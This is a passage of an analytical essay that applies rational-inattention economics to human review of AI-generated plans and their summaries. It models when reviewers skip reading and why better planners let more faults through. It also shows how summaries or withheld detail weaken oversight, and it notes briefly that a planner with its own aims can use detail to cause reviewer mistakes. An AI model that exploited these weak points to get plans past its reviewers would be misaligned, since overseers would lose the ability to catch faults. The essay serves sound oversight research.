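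attention cost = λ × (entropy before reading − expected entropy after reading)

These models usually use natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The plan in the earlier example gains 10 if it is sound, loses 90 if it is faulty, and has a fault rate of 5%. Its entropy is 0.20 nats. If λ is 20, finding out for certain whether the plan is faulty has an attention cost of 4.0, slightly less than the 4.5 that perfect information is worth. The reviewer can do better by learning less, since the best way of reading adds 3.4 to the expected payoff at an attention cost of 1.9, for a net gain of 1.5.

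Matějka and McKay justify the Shannon cost by imagining a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each at the same cost. The average number of questions needed in a well-designed series is proportional to the expected fall in entropy. This is a little odd for a single plan, since a plan with a 5% fault rate has only 0.29 bits of entropy and a reviewer can't ask a fraction of a question. It makes more sense for batches, because a reviewer with ten plans could ask whether any of them is faulty, and ask about individual plans only if the answer is yes. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, gives a formal version of the argument, which holds as the number of repetitions grows without limit.

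### One belief for each verdict

A reviewer who reads optimally ends up with at most one posterior belief for each verdict. Suppose close reading could leave the reviewer believing that the probability of a fault is 1% or that it is 3%, and they would approve in either case. Reading a little less closely would merge these two beliefs into their average. The verdicts and the expected payoff would stay the same, but the reading would take less attention, because the entropy of the averaged belief is higher than the average entropy of the two original beliefs, so the closer reading was not optimal.

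This goes further than skipping harmless parts like the settings page in the three-part plan, because a reviewer who is going to approve should learn only that the plan is safe enough, not how safe it is. Yang (2011), in *Optimality of Securitized Debt with Endogenous and Flexible Information Acquisition*, reaches the same conclusion for a buyer who must accept or refuse an offer of a security. Yang compares choosing what to learn with hiring an analyst to write a report on whatever matters to the client.

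The conclusion depends on which verdicts are available. If the reviewer can also send the plan back with a note about what to fix, each possible note counts as a separate verdict, so knowing which part has the fault becomes useful.

With only two verdicts, two numbers describe everything the reviewer's reading achieves: the chance of approving a sound plan and the chance of approving a faulty one. Let v be the payoff of approving relative to rejecting, here 10 or −90, and let P₀ be the share of all plans that the reviewer approves. Matějka and McKay show that

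P(approve | v) = P₀ exp(v/λ) / (P₀ exp(v/λ) + 1 − P₀)

This is a version of the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe choices that look partly random. It is easier to read as odds. The odds of approving a particular plan are the odds of approving plans in general, P₀ / (1 − P₀), multiplied by exp(v/λ). The general odds reflect the reviewer's prior leaning, and exp(v/λ) reflects the plan's true merits. When attention takes a lot of effort, exp(v/λ) is close to 1 and the leaning mostly decides the verdict, whereas the merits mostly decide it when attention takes little effort.

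The reviewer doesn't know v before reading, so the formula describes the result of reading, not a calculation in the reviewer's head. P₀ also follows from the reviewer's choice of what to learn, and changes with the fault rate, the payoffs and λ. The payoffs and λ affect the verdicts only through their ratio, so doubling both the gain and the loss has the same effect as halving λ.

### When the reviewer doesn't read

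Sometimes the best way of reading is not to read. Matějka and McKay show that the best P₀ is the one that maximises

λ E[ln(P₀ exp(v/λ) + 1 − P₀)]

where the average is over the reviewer's prior belief. As P₀ increases, this expression either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises and then falls. It is therefore best to approve everything if the expression is still rising when P₀ reaches 1. Its slope there is λ(1 − E[exp(−v/λ)]), so the reviewer should approve unread if

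E[exp(−v/λ)] ≤ 1

By the same reasoning at P₀ = 0, the reviewer should reject unread if

E[exp(v/λ)] ≤ 1

and should read if neither condition holds. Yang states both conditions for the buyer of a security.

In the example with λ = 20, exp(−v/λ) is 0.61 for a sound plan, which is 0.39 below 1, and 90 for a faulty one, which is 89 above 1. Approving unread therefore requires at least about 226 sound plans for every faulty one, or a fault rate of at most 0.44%. A reviewer who can't read at all breaks even at only nine sound plans for every faulty one. Rejecting unread requires a fault rate of at least 39.6%.

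| λ | Approve unread | Read | Reject unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | up to 0.44% | 0.44% to 39.6% | from 39.6% |
| 50 | up to 3.5% | 3.5% to 21.0% | from 21.0% |
| 200 | up to 7.9% | 7.9% to 12.4% | from 12.4% |

As the cost of attention rises, the range in which the reviewer reads narrows around the break-even rate of 10%, but it never disappears. A reviewer who is exactly undecided always gains by learning a little, because the Shannon cost has no fixed part, such as the effort of opening the document.

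Being able to read partially can change whether a reviewer reads at all. Suppose the fault rate is 1% and λ is 20. Learning for certain whether the plan is faulty would add 0.9 to the expected payoff at an attention cost of 1.12, so a reviewer who had to read everything or nothing would approve the plan without reading it. A reviewer who can choose how precisely to read does read, but gains only 0.05, because the best reading adds 0.42 to the expected payoff and costs 0.37. Near the thresholds, a reviewer who makes the wrong choice about whether to read loses little.

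Adding an option can also lead a reviewer to start reading. Suppose the fault rate is 0.4%, so that with λ = 20 the reviewer approves every plan without reading it. The team then adds a button that releases the change to all customers at once, which gains 30 if the plan is sound and loses 900 if it is faulty. This option is attractive but risky, so the plan is now worth reading first, and the reviewer rejects about one plan in 200. The new option has made rejection more likely, even though the payoff from rejecting is unchanged. Matějka and McKay prove that this can happen in general. It cannot happen in the standard models of random choice, in which people pick the option that appeals to them most at the time.

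### A better planner and less reading

After reading, the reviewer's belief is always at one of the two thresholds. With λ = 20, the reviewer either approves the plan, believing it has a 0.44% chance of being faulty, or rejects it, believing the chance is 39.6%. These two beliefs are the same for any initial fault rate between 0.44% and 39.6%.

The odds formula explains why. Let a be the probability of a fault in an approved plan and r the probability in a rejected one. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a to r equals exp(v/λ) for a faulty plan, and the ratio of 1 − a to 1 − r equals exp(v/λ) for a sound plan:

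a = r × exp(−90/λ)

1 − a = (1 − r) × exp(10/λ)

These two equations determine a and r, and neither contains the fault rate. The fault rate determines only how often the reviewer arrives at each belief, since the two beliefs must average to the prior.

| Fault rate | Plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Sound plans rejected | Faults among approved plans | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
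| 20% | 50% | 1.1% | 38% | 0.44% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 76% | 3.3% | 16% | 0.44% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 88% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 0.44% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 98.6% | 43% | 0.9% | 0.44% | 0.4 |
| 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% | 0 |

If the planner improves and its fault rate drops from 5% to 1%, the share of faulty plans that the reviewer approves rises from about 8% to 43%. The reviewer is applying the same standard as before, reading until further reassurance is no longer worth the attention it takes, though this can look like complacency from the outside. The decision to stop depends on the reviewer's current belief about the plan, not the initial one. Plans from a good planner start closer to the stopping point, so the reviewer reads less of them and is more likely to approve a faulty one.

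When the planner's fault rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of faulty plans the reviewer approves barely changes, going from 3.9 to 4.3 per 1,000 plans. However, the reviewer uses four-fifths less attention and rejects only 9 sound plans per 1,000 instead of 70. Further improvements in the planner reduce the number of executed faults only once the fault rate is below 0.44% and the reviewer has stopped reading.

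So the same faulty plan is more than five times as likely to pass if it comes from the planner with the better record. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring. An employer who expects more from one group of applicants uses that expectation to choose what to learn, and ends up favouring that group by more than the difference in expected quality.

The cost of attention, λ, matters at least as much as the fault rate. With a fault rate of 5%, raising λ from 20 to 50 increases the share of faulty plans that the reviewer approves from 8% to 63%. A reviewer whose workload has grown may therefore let far more faults through without becoming less conscientious.

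### Other ways of pricing attention

Much of the pattern above does not depend on entropy, although the numbers do. Dean describes a wider family of costs, the uniformly posterior-separable costs. Each takes a convex function of the reviewer's belief and sets the cost of reading equal to the function's average over the posterior beliefs minus its value at the prior. For the Shannon cost, the function is λ times negative entropy.

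Another cost function in the family is proportional to the expected fall in p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With a multiplier of 500, the reviewer in the example reads if the planner's fault rate is between 5% and 15%, and stops when her estimate of the probability of a fault reaches either 5% or 15%. The thresholds have changed, but the fault rate among approved plans still doesn't depend on the planner's fault rate within that range. Dean calls this property "locally invariant posteriors" and shows that the whole family has it.

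Under the Shannon cost, unlike most others in the family, it makes no difference how finely one divides up cases that have the same payoffs. Dean's example has two equally likely states, one favouring action A and the other action B. If the second state is split into two that both favour B, the Shannon cost implies that the person will choose correctly just as often as before, and equally often in each. Applied to plans, this means that a reviewer should overlook a missing file and a subtle timing error equally often if both would cause the same loss, which few people who have reviewed code would believe. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) derives a more flexible cost that makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

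### Reading one passage at a time

In these models the reviewer chooses how to read at the start, but real reviewers go through a plan passage by passage and can stop at any point. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the best stopping rule for an inspector who examines items one at a time at a constant cost per item. The inspector updates the odds after each observation and stops when the odds cross an upper or lower limit.

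A plan review can work in the same way. Suppose each suspicious passage doubles the odds of a fault and each reassuring one halves them. The reviewer approves once the probability of a fault falls to 0.44% and rejects once it rises to 39.6%. If the reviewer starts from a 5% probability, the odds have to fall by a factor of 12 for approval or rise by a factor of 12 for rejection, which takes about four more passages of one kind than the other. If the reviewer starts from 1%, the odds have to fall by a factor of only 2.3 for approval but rise by a factor of 65 for rejection. Two reassuring passages at the beginning are then enough to end the review, and a faulty plan can easily begin with two.

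If every passage takes the same effort and the reviewer can read indefinitely, Wald's limits don't depend on the initial belief either, because whether the next passage is worth reading depends only on the current odds. A deadline changes this, because the reviewer has to give a verdict at whatever belief he or she has reached when time runs out. Reviews that began far from both limits are the most likely to be cut off.

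Maćkowiak and colleagues cite work by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack that relates the cost of a way of reading to the cost of sampling evidence step by step. So a model in which the reviewer chooses everything in advance can be a reasonable shorthand for one in which the reviewer decides while reading. But the shorthand leaves out the order of reading, and in a real plan the planner decides what comes first.

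### What a record of verdicts can reveal

Nobody can observe a reviewer's attention cost directly. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) ask what an outsider could conclude from verdicts alone, without assuming a Shannon cost or any other form. The outsider needs to know how often the person chose each option in each state of the world. For a reviewer, that means how often they approved sound plans and how often they approved faulty ones.

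They derive two conditions. One is that each verdict must be the best one given what the reviewer had evidently learned. The break-even rate in the example is 10%, so less than 10% of the approved plans should be faulty, and more than 10% of the rejected plans should be. If only 5% of the rejected plans were faulty, the reviewer would have done better to approve them all, and no attention cost could explain the mistake.

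The other condition compares different situations. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 plans in which a fault loses 90 and 1,000 similar plans in which it loses 40. Each batch contains 50 faulty plans, and a sound plan always gains 10. The reviewer rejects the same number of sound plans in both batches, but approves 25 faulty plans when a fault loses 90 and only 10 when it loses 40. Each set of verdicts could be reasonable on its own. But if the reviewer had swapped the two ways of reading, 15 of the approved faults would have moved from the first batch to the second, reducing total losses by 750. The swap would have left the total attention cost unchanged, whatever it was, so the reviewer divided attention badly between the batches.

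Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If neither switching verdicts nor reshuffling ways of reading would raise the total payoff, the reviewer's behaviour is optimal under some attention cost. The same two conditions apply if the reviewer gathers information step by step, so an outsider can't tell from a record of verdicts whether the reviewer planned the reading in advance. Caplin and Dean also extend the test to cases where the outsider knows neither the reviewer's prior belief nor the payoffs, though the test is then easier to pass.

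A record that passes the test puts limits on the attention cost. Suppose the reviewer had instead approved 10 faulty plans in the high-stakes batch and 25 in the low-stakes one. The reviewer read closely enough to avoid 15 more faulty approvals when this saved 15 × 90 = 1,350, but not when it would have saved 15 × 40 = 600. The attention cost of the closer reading must therefore have been between 0.60 and 1.35 per plan. More batches with different stakes would narrow the range.

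An outsider who assumes a Shannon cost can calculate λ from a single batch. By the odds formula, the odds of approving a sound plan are exp(100/λ) times the odds of approving a faulty one, since the payoffs differ by 100. If a reviewer approves 93% of sound plans and 8% of faulty ones, this factor is about 150. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so λ is about 20.

In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Wang (2026) made a much more elaborate estimate of this sort using data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers look at short job postings and decide whether to take the jobs. The estimated cost of information was lowest, and close to zero, when a posting specified both the task and how much work it involved. In the model, halving the cost raises the average chance of taking a task from 2.6% to 8.9%, and removing it raises the chance to 12.9%. Workers turn down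 most postings, so lowering the cost makes them accept more. The estimates also suggest that λ depends on how a text is written as well as on who reads it, which is presumably true of plans too.

For plan review, the main obstacle is finding out which plans were faulty. Faults in approved plans may eventually show up, but nobody carries out a rejected plan, so a team would have to investigate a sample of rejections to learn how many were sound.

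### A known fault rate

The reviewer in these models knows the fault rate. Maćkowiak and colleagues say that the theory doesn't require such beliefs to be correct, but that wrong ones do more damage than in other models because they also misdirect attention.

A reviewer who underestimates the fault rate can approve many more faulty plans. Suppose the reviewer believes that 1% of plans are faulty when the true figure is 5%, and reads accordingly, with λ = 20. The reviewer will then approve 43% of the faulty plans. In a batch of 1,000 plans, that is about 22 faulty plans approved, compared with 4 for a reviewer who knew the true rate. The fault rate among approved plans is 2.3% instead of 0.44%. If the reviewer believes the rate is 0.4%, they approve all 50 faulty plans unread.

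The fault rate among approved plans therefore stays constant only if the reviewer keeps track of how reliable the planner is. If a new version of the planner is worse, or the team gives it harder tasks, faults will get through at a higher rate until somebody notices.

### Freedom to learn anything

A rationally inattentive reviewer can learn whatever is most useful, as if a well-informed colleague were ready to answer any question. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider this realistic when information is plentiful and well organised, as in a structured CV or a subject covered in detail on the internet. They contrast this with a prospector who must drill a well to find out whether there is oil underground.

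Sims (2006), *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, drew the same distinction between processing information that is already available and producing it through investigation. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely, each yields one bit, but Sims thought it "no help to decision making to think of them as bits".

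A reviewer can find out whether a plan deletes a table by reading it, and the Shannon cost may be a fair approximation of the effort that takes. Finding out whether the backup works, or whether another team's network blocks the design, requires an investigation, and the effort that takes doesn't depend on how uncertain the reviewer is.

The theory also assumes that reviewers choose the best way to read a plan, although working that out takes attention too. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that people can work out a strategy once, or stumble on one through experience, and then reuse it, as a manager does who looks through hundreds of CVs a day and knows where to look. They expect the theory to work less well for quick decisions in new situations, such as when a car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control. It therefore probably describes someone who approves similar plans every day better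 than someone reviewing a first plan in unfamiliar code.

### Equal difficulty

Under the Shannon cost, the effort of telling two things apart depends only on how likely they are. Maćkowiak and colleagues give a counterexample in which it is much harder to see whether a screen shows 49 or 51 balls of one colour than whether it shows 10 or 90. The two tasks would take equal effort only if the number were written on the screen or someone could say it.

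The Shannon cost is also unrealistic for rare faults. Learning about something almost certain costs almost nothing, because there is hardly any entropy to remove. In the example, if a fault loses 990 instead of 90 and λ is still 20, the reviewer approves a plan without reading it only if fewer than one plan in eight billion trillion is faulty. This is an absurd description of any reviewer, since reading ten pages takes about as long whether the chance of a fault is one in a hundred or one in a million. If a complete reading had a fixed cost of 1, the reviewer would approve without reading at any fault rate up to 0.1%, which is at least believable.

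The Shannon cost is therefore probably a poor guide to reading for rare disasters. Using it means assuming that the reviewer can find a very rare fault with little attention, for instance by asking one question about a huge batch of plans. That assumption roughly fits an automated check that searches every plan for dangerous commands, but not a person reading plans one by one.

### Choosing from a list or choosing freely

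Unlike rational inattention, value-of-information analysis starts from a list of the checks or parts the reviewer could read, each with its own cost.

At a fault rate of 5%, the check for unsupported claims is worth 1.75 per plan. Its Shannon cost with λ = 20 is 0.69, so its net gain is 1.06. The best way of reading has a net gain of 1.54 at the same λ, because the reviewer can choose exactly how much evidence to gather for and against. No check or combination of checks could have a higher net gain at that λ.

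Rational inattention is therefore useful for setting an upper limit, and for predicting how a reviewer will respond when the planner improves or the pile of plans grows. It can't be used to decide that the database changes should be read before the layout, because it doesn't describe the parts of a plan or how hard each is to understand. The reviewer needs the list for that. But the upper limit can show whether a better list is worth making. With a fault rate of 1% and λ = 20, the limit is only 0.05 per plan, so a team would gain little from a better list unless it also made the plans easier to read.

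## When a summary improves the verdict and when it worsens it

A reviewer usually sees the summary before deciding how much of the plan to read, so the summary both informs the reviewer and affects how much more they learn. Even an accurate summary can make verdicts worse if it discourages reading that would have been useful.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this sequence for AI advice in general. In their model, a person receives free advice, updates their beliefs, decides how much more to learn at an attention cost, and then acts. They judge the advice by decision quality, which is the expected payoff of the verdict without subtracting the attention cost. But the person decides what to learn by maximising net value, which is decision quality minus that cost. Decision quality and net value can move in opposite directions. This matters in plan review because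 the reviewer does the reading, while customers or colleagues may suffer most of the loss from a bad verdict.

### Plans that are either sound or faulty

If there are only two possible states, such as a sound plan and a faulty one, a free summary never lowers decision quality on average. Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of verdicts, any payoffs and any cost in the uniformly posterior-separable family, which includes the Shannon cost.

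Let G(p) be the decision quality of a reviewer who starts with a fault probability of p and reads optimally. A summary moves the reviewer from p to one of several new beliefs, which average to p. Decision quality is therefore the average of G over the new beliefs with the summary, and G(p) without it. A summary can never lower decision quality if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If G is not convex, then for some prior belief, a summary with only two possible messages can lower decision quality.

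With two states, G is always convex. In the earlier example, where a sound plan gains 10 and a faulty one loses 90, a reviewer who can't read gets the larger of 0 and 10 − 100p. This payoff falls in a straight line until p reaches 10% and is flat after that, so it is convex. A reviewer with an attention cost of λ = 20 reads if p is between 0.44% and 39.6%, and always ends up at one of those two beliefs. Within that range, G follows the straight line between the payoffs at the two ends, 9.56 and 0. Replacing a piece of a convex curve with a straight line between two of its points leaves it convex.

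Suppose the summary reports whether the plan's assumptions include an unsupported claim. The fault probability moves from 5% to 24% if they do and to 2.3% if they don't. In both cases the reviewer would read on and stop at one of the same two beliefs as before. The summary therefore saves effort without improving the verdicts, since the attention cost falls by 0.69 and decision quality stays at 8.45.

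A summary improves verdicts only if it leaves the reviewer better informed than reading the plan alone would have. Suppose 60% of plans carry a "low risk" label and have a fault probability of 0.1%, while the other 40% have a fault probability of 12.4%. The reviewer approves the labelled plans unread, with more confidence than reading would have given, and decision quality rises to 8.60. So to make verdicts better and not just faster, a planner should put evidence in the summary that the reviewer would not have thought worth gathering, such as the result of a long test run.

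### More false approvals and more effort

Accuracy can improve on average while one kind of mistake becomes more common. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person with limited attention who receives accurate but incomplete information from a machine, which takes no effort to absorb. They find that the machine always improves overall accuracy, but can increase false positives and make the person work harder.

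Their formulas show how this happens. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 whether the plan is sound or faulty, λ is 1, and only 25% of plans are sound. The reviewer would read a plan only if its chance of being sound were between 27% and 73%, and so rejects every plan unread and is right 75% of the time. If an automated check then eliminates half of all plans, all of them faulty, half of the remaining plans are sound, which makes them worth reading.

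| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 75% | 86.6% |
| Faulty plans approved, as a share of all plans | 0% | 6.7% |
| Sound plans rejected, as a share of all plans | 25% | 6.7% |
| Attention cost | 0 | 0.06 |

Boyacı and colleagues find that machine input increases a person's effort when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. Without the input, such a person would decide after little or no reading, but the input makes reading worthwhile.

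The reviewer in this example considers the two mistakes equally bad. If the organisation thinks approving a faulty plan is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, its average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.67 per plan. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it measures decision quality by the payoffs that guide the reviewer. A team that introduces summaries should therefore count false approvals separately from overall accuracy and make sure its reviewers know how harmful a false approval is.

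### An accurate summary that stops useful reading

Real plans differ in how much good or harm they would do, so two states are rarely enough. Plans with the same payoffs can share a state, but a plan worth 1 and a plan worth 3 need separate states.

Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which a perfectly accurate signal lowers decision quality. In it, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, but the same numbers could describe a reviewer with λ = 1 who receives three kinds of plan. Rejecting any of them is worth 0.

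| Kind of plan | Probability | Payoff of approving | Approved without a summary | Approved with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor improvement | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Faulty | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Major improvement | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without a summary, the reviewer reads enough to approve most major improvements and almost half of the minor ones, while approving very few faulty plans. Decision quality is 0.364 and the attention cost is 0.244, so the net value is 0.120.

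Now the planner adds a summary that reveals only whether the plan is a major improvement. If it is, the reviewer approves it unread. If it isn't, the plan has a one-third chance of being a minor improvement and a two-thirds chance of being faulty. Rejecting a plan unread is best when the average of exp(v/λ) is at most 1. That average was 2.85 before the summary and is now 0.94 for plans that aren't major improvements, so the reviewer rejects them all unread. Decision quality falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but net value rises to 0.300 because the reviewer no longer uses any attention.

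With the summary, the reviewer gains 0.043 by catching every major improvement and 0.026 by avoiding the few faulty approvals, but loses all the minor improvements, which were worth 0.133. Before, the reviewer read both to find the major improvements and to tell the minor ones from the faulty plans. The summary makes reading unnecessary for the first and more valuable purpose, and the second is not worth the effort on its own. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown".

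Whether the same summary helps or harms depends on how much the reviewer would have read without it. The same model gives these results for other attention costs:

| λ | Decision quality without a summary | Decision quality with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.300 |

A very busy reviewer (λ = 2) would reject nearly everything without the summary and benefits greatly from it. A reviewer with λ = 0.5 still reads after the summary, but less than they would without it, so their verdicts get slightly worse.

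Chen and colleagues show that the harm in their example persists when the probabilities, payoffs and attention cost change slightly. But they constructed the example to prove that harm is possible, so it doesn't show how often real summaries cause harm.

This summary would have failed the sufficiency test, because the unread detail could still reverse the verdict on a plan that isn't a major improvement. The best remedy is to report whether the plan is sound, which would raise decision quality to 0.6. If the planner can't tell, it could make the rest of the plan easier to read. Cutting λ by a fifth would bring decision quality with the summary back to about 0.36. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether coarse recommendations, confidence flags and summaries of explanations lead people to skip further tests or verification when those checks matter.

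### Why this doesn't contradict Good's theorem

Good's theorem is that free information can't lower the expected value of whatever payoff a person is trying to maximise. A reviewer who has seen the summary chooses how to read and which verdict to give, trying to maximise net value, so a free summary can't lower expected net value. It can still lower decision quality, which is only part of net value, because the reviewer may give up some of it to save effort.

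Under some attention cost functions, a summary can reduce even the net value of a review (decision quality minus attention cost). Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the Shannon cost if the summary is free. The reviewer could ignore the summary and read as before, which on average would take no more attention than it did without the summary. So if decision quality falls, the attention cost must fall by at least as much.

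They also give an example with a different cost, based on the squares of the probabilities, in which both measures fall. The payoffs are still 1, −3 and 3, but the three kinds of plan have probabilities of 32.5%, 37.5% and 30%, and the summary is less precise. Decision quality drops from 1.11 to 0.86 and net value from 0.63 to 0.50. Good's assumption that observing is harmless in itself fails here, because under this cost the same way of reading can require more attention after the summary than before it. Whether anything like this happens to real readers is an empirical question, but a summary that misleads them about how the plan works could plausibly make the details harder to absorb.

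Which measure a team should care about depends on how the reviewer uses the saved attention. In the example of the three kinds of plan, the summary saves attention worth 0.244 and lowers decision quality by 0.064. If the reviewer uses the time to check other plans, and those checks produce at least 27% of the attention's value as measured by λ, the team gains overall. If λ mostly reflects boredom and the reviewer just finishes work earlier, the people affected by the verdicts are worse off.

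### A routine category that draws attention from serious ones

A summary can also worsen decisions by redirecting attention. Chen and colleagues show this with a triage problem. Suppose the reviewer must send each plan to the right specialist. Three kinds of plan raise serious issues, with security, data or payments. Each of these has a probability of 12.7%, and recognising it correctly is worth 30. The fourth kind is routine, has a probability of 62%, and is worth 5 to recognise. λ is 100.

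Without a summary, the reviewer never classifies a plan as routine, even though most plans are. A blind guess of "security" is worth 3.8 on average, compared with 3.1 for "routine." The reviewer uses all their attention to tell the three serious kinds apart. Decision quality is 4.594.

The summary then sorts plans into two groups. In the larger group, which contains 80% of plans, the chance that a plan is routine rises to 70%. The reviewer now classifies 85% of these plans as routine and reads them less closely. In the other group, the chance falls to 30%, and the reviewer still ignores the routine category. Overall, decision quality falls to 4.567, while net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349.

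The loss is only 0.6%, and it depends on a particular pattern of stakes. Suppose there are m serious categories, each worth w, and the reviewer starts to consider a routine category worth w₀. With E = exp(w/λ) and E₀ = exp(w₀/λ), Chen and colleagues' test implies that a summary can do harm in this way if

w₀E₀ / (E₀ − 1) < mwE / ((E − 1)(E − 1 + m))

In the example, the left side is 102.5 and the right side is 103.7, so the condition barely holds. It would fail if recognising a routine plan were worth more than about 7. With only one or two serious categories it cannot hold, because the left side is always greater than λ and the right side is then less than λ.

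Chen and colleagues also prove that, under the Shannon cost, summaries never lower decision quality if all the categories have equal stakes or if there are only three categories. These results don't apply to a reviewer who can only approve or reject, because they require a different correct answer for each state, and approval is correct for both minor and major improvements.

Anyone designing a summary should be careful with labels like "probably routine". If 70% of the plans with that label are routine, the other 30% may contain most of what is at stake, and the label leads reviewers to give them less attention.

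### More informative and more readable summaries

Adding a little information to a harmful summary may make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a harmful summary exists, there is a series of increasingly informative summaries along which decision quality first falls and then rises.

In the example with three kinds of plan, suppose the planner starts with no summary and then, in a growing share of cases, reveals whether the plan is a major improvement. Decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. The planner then starts to reveal exactly which kind of plan it is, also in a growing share of cases, and decision quality rises towards 0.6. It doesn't get back to 0.364 until the planner reveals the exact kind in 21% of cases. A team that tested only the early versions might conclude that summaries are harmful, and one that tested only the last would miss the earlier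 drop in decision quality.

In another of their examples, a reviewer chooses between two risky options and a safe one. Each risky option gains 6 in the state that suits it and loses 12 in the opposite state, while the safe option always gains 3. Without a summary, the reviewer reads enough to choose between the risky options, and decision quality is 5.36, compared with 5.72 under full information. A vague summary that is equally likely to contain either of two messages lowers decision quality to 4.42, because one of the messages leaves the reviewer so unsure that he or she nearly always takes the safe option instead of reading on.

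Making a summary easier to read can also worsen the verdict. Chen and colleagues extend their model to include the attention needed to read the advice. If reading the summary takes more attention per unit of information than reading the plan, the reviewer ignores it, so a summary that would have worsened the verdict has no effect. In a numerical example, decision quality is 3.71 without any advice and 3.47 when the advice takes no effort to read. It is lowest, at 3.45, when the advice takes moderate effort to read, because the person learns less from it but still enough to discourage further checking. When the advice is hard enough to read, the person ignores it and decision quality returns to 3.71.

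Clear writing is still worthwhile, because an unreadable summary protects the reviewer only by being useless. But readers' ratings of how clear a summary is would be poor evidence that it improves verdicts. A better test would record what reviewers open and check after reading the summary, along with their verdicts.

### What a well-meaning planner might leave out

In Chen and colleagues' model, the reviewer can still learn anything about the plan after seeing the summary, but a planner might instead control everything the reviewer can learn. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study an adviser who cares only about decision quality and provides information to someone who finds it costly to process. They prove that showing everything is best in every decision problem if and only if there is only one issue.

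An issue here means a dimension of information. With two possible states, the reviewer only has to learn which one holds, and a single probability describes their belief. A forty-page plan that either works or fails in one particular way therefore has one issue, however many headings or subjects it covers. With three states, the belief takes two probabilities to describe, so even a one-line plan with three possible outcomes has more than one issue.

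A reviewer with several issues to check may concentrate on a distinction that takes little effort and neglect one that matters more for the verdict. Removing some information can then redirect the reviewer's attention. With only one issue, the reviewer can't spend attention on the wrong thing, which is also why harm in Chen and colleagues' model requires at least three states.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) works out what a teacher should withhold from a student in one example. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0), and the student can give any answer between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance between the student's answer and the correct one. The attention cost is κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning.

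Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.8. If the teacher explains everything, the student learns only enough to rule out either "true" or "false" for each question and never learns which questions are uncertain, so the average loss is 0.22. If the teacher presents 21% of the true and false questions as uncertain, the student pays full attention and the average loss falls to 0.14. The message "uncertain" is now less precise, so telling it apart from the others takes less attention. The distinction is still useful because the student's answers to the three messages are just as far apart as before.

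The teacher's best policy depends on the attention cost, κ. When the answers are equally likely, the teacher should explain everything if κ is at most 0.5, and downplay some clear answers, as above, if κ is between 0.5 and 0.86. If κ is between 0.86 and 2, the teacher should exaggerate by presenting uncertain questions as true or false, which leads to more frequent but smaller mistakes. If κ is above 2, the student ignores anything the teacher says.

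This is weak support for cutting detail from AI plans. In the model, the teacher knows the correct answers, and the student knows exactly how often the teacher blurs an answer and interprets each message accordingly. A planner may be wrong about whether a detail matters, and if it deletes the detail, nobody can find the mistake by reading the plan. Collapsing the detail doesn't count as withholding it in this model, since the reviewer can still choose to learn it.

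### A firm recommendation or all the details

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether to give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary". Their reader, like a reviewer, chooses between two actions. Lipnowski and colleagues describe the attention cost in their own model as the effort of processing available data, and in Bloedel and Segal's as the effort of deciphering what the adviser has communicated. In Bloedel and Segal's model, even irrelevant variation in a summary's wording takes attention to follow.

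Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains that a well-meaning adviser does best to give a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and the stakes are highest, and full information about the cases in between. If a plan would obviously destroy customer records, the summary should just recommend rejection, without distinguishing a terrible plan from an even worse one. If a plan has moderate benefits and moderate risks, the summary should set out both in detail. This policy leads the reader to pay closer attention to the intermediate cases and more attention overall.

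Bloedel and Segal note that full disclosure is always best when the reader has a fixed amount of attention and will use all of it, because the adviser can't gain more attention by withholding anything and the reader can ignore whatever isn't useful. So a reviewer who must spend twenty minutes on every plan should have access to everything, while a curated summary makes more sense for someone who is free to stop after two minutes.

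The mixed policy also requires the adviser to commit to it in advance. The adviser in this model cares about the verdict but doesn't bear the effort of reading, so the adviser always wants the reader to pay more attention than the reader would choose to. Without a commitment, the adviser would exaggerate the stakes, and the reader would learn to discount the exaggeration. Bloedel and Segal show that the adviser could then convey at most whether approval is better or worse than rejection. A team might achieve some commitment by setting rules for summaries beforehand, such as defining "high risk" in terms of expected losses and comparing the labels with what later happens. An adviser who wants a different verdict than the reader does can use detail to cause mistakes, and this problem arises for planners with aims of their own.

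### Misjudging how reliable a summary is

All these models assume a Bayesian reader who knows how the adviser chooses each message. The summary can sometimes be wrong, but the reader has to know how often. Boyacı and colleagues extend their result to a machine whose positive and negative findings are both inconclusive, and accuracy still never falls.

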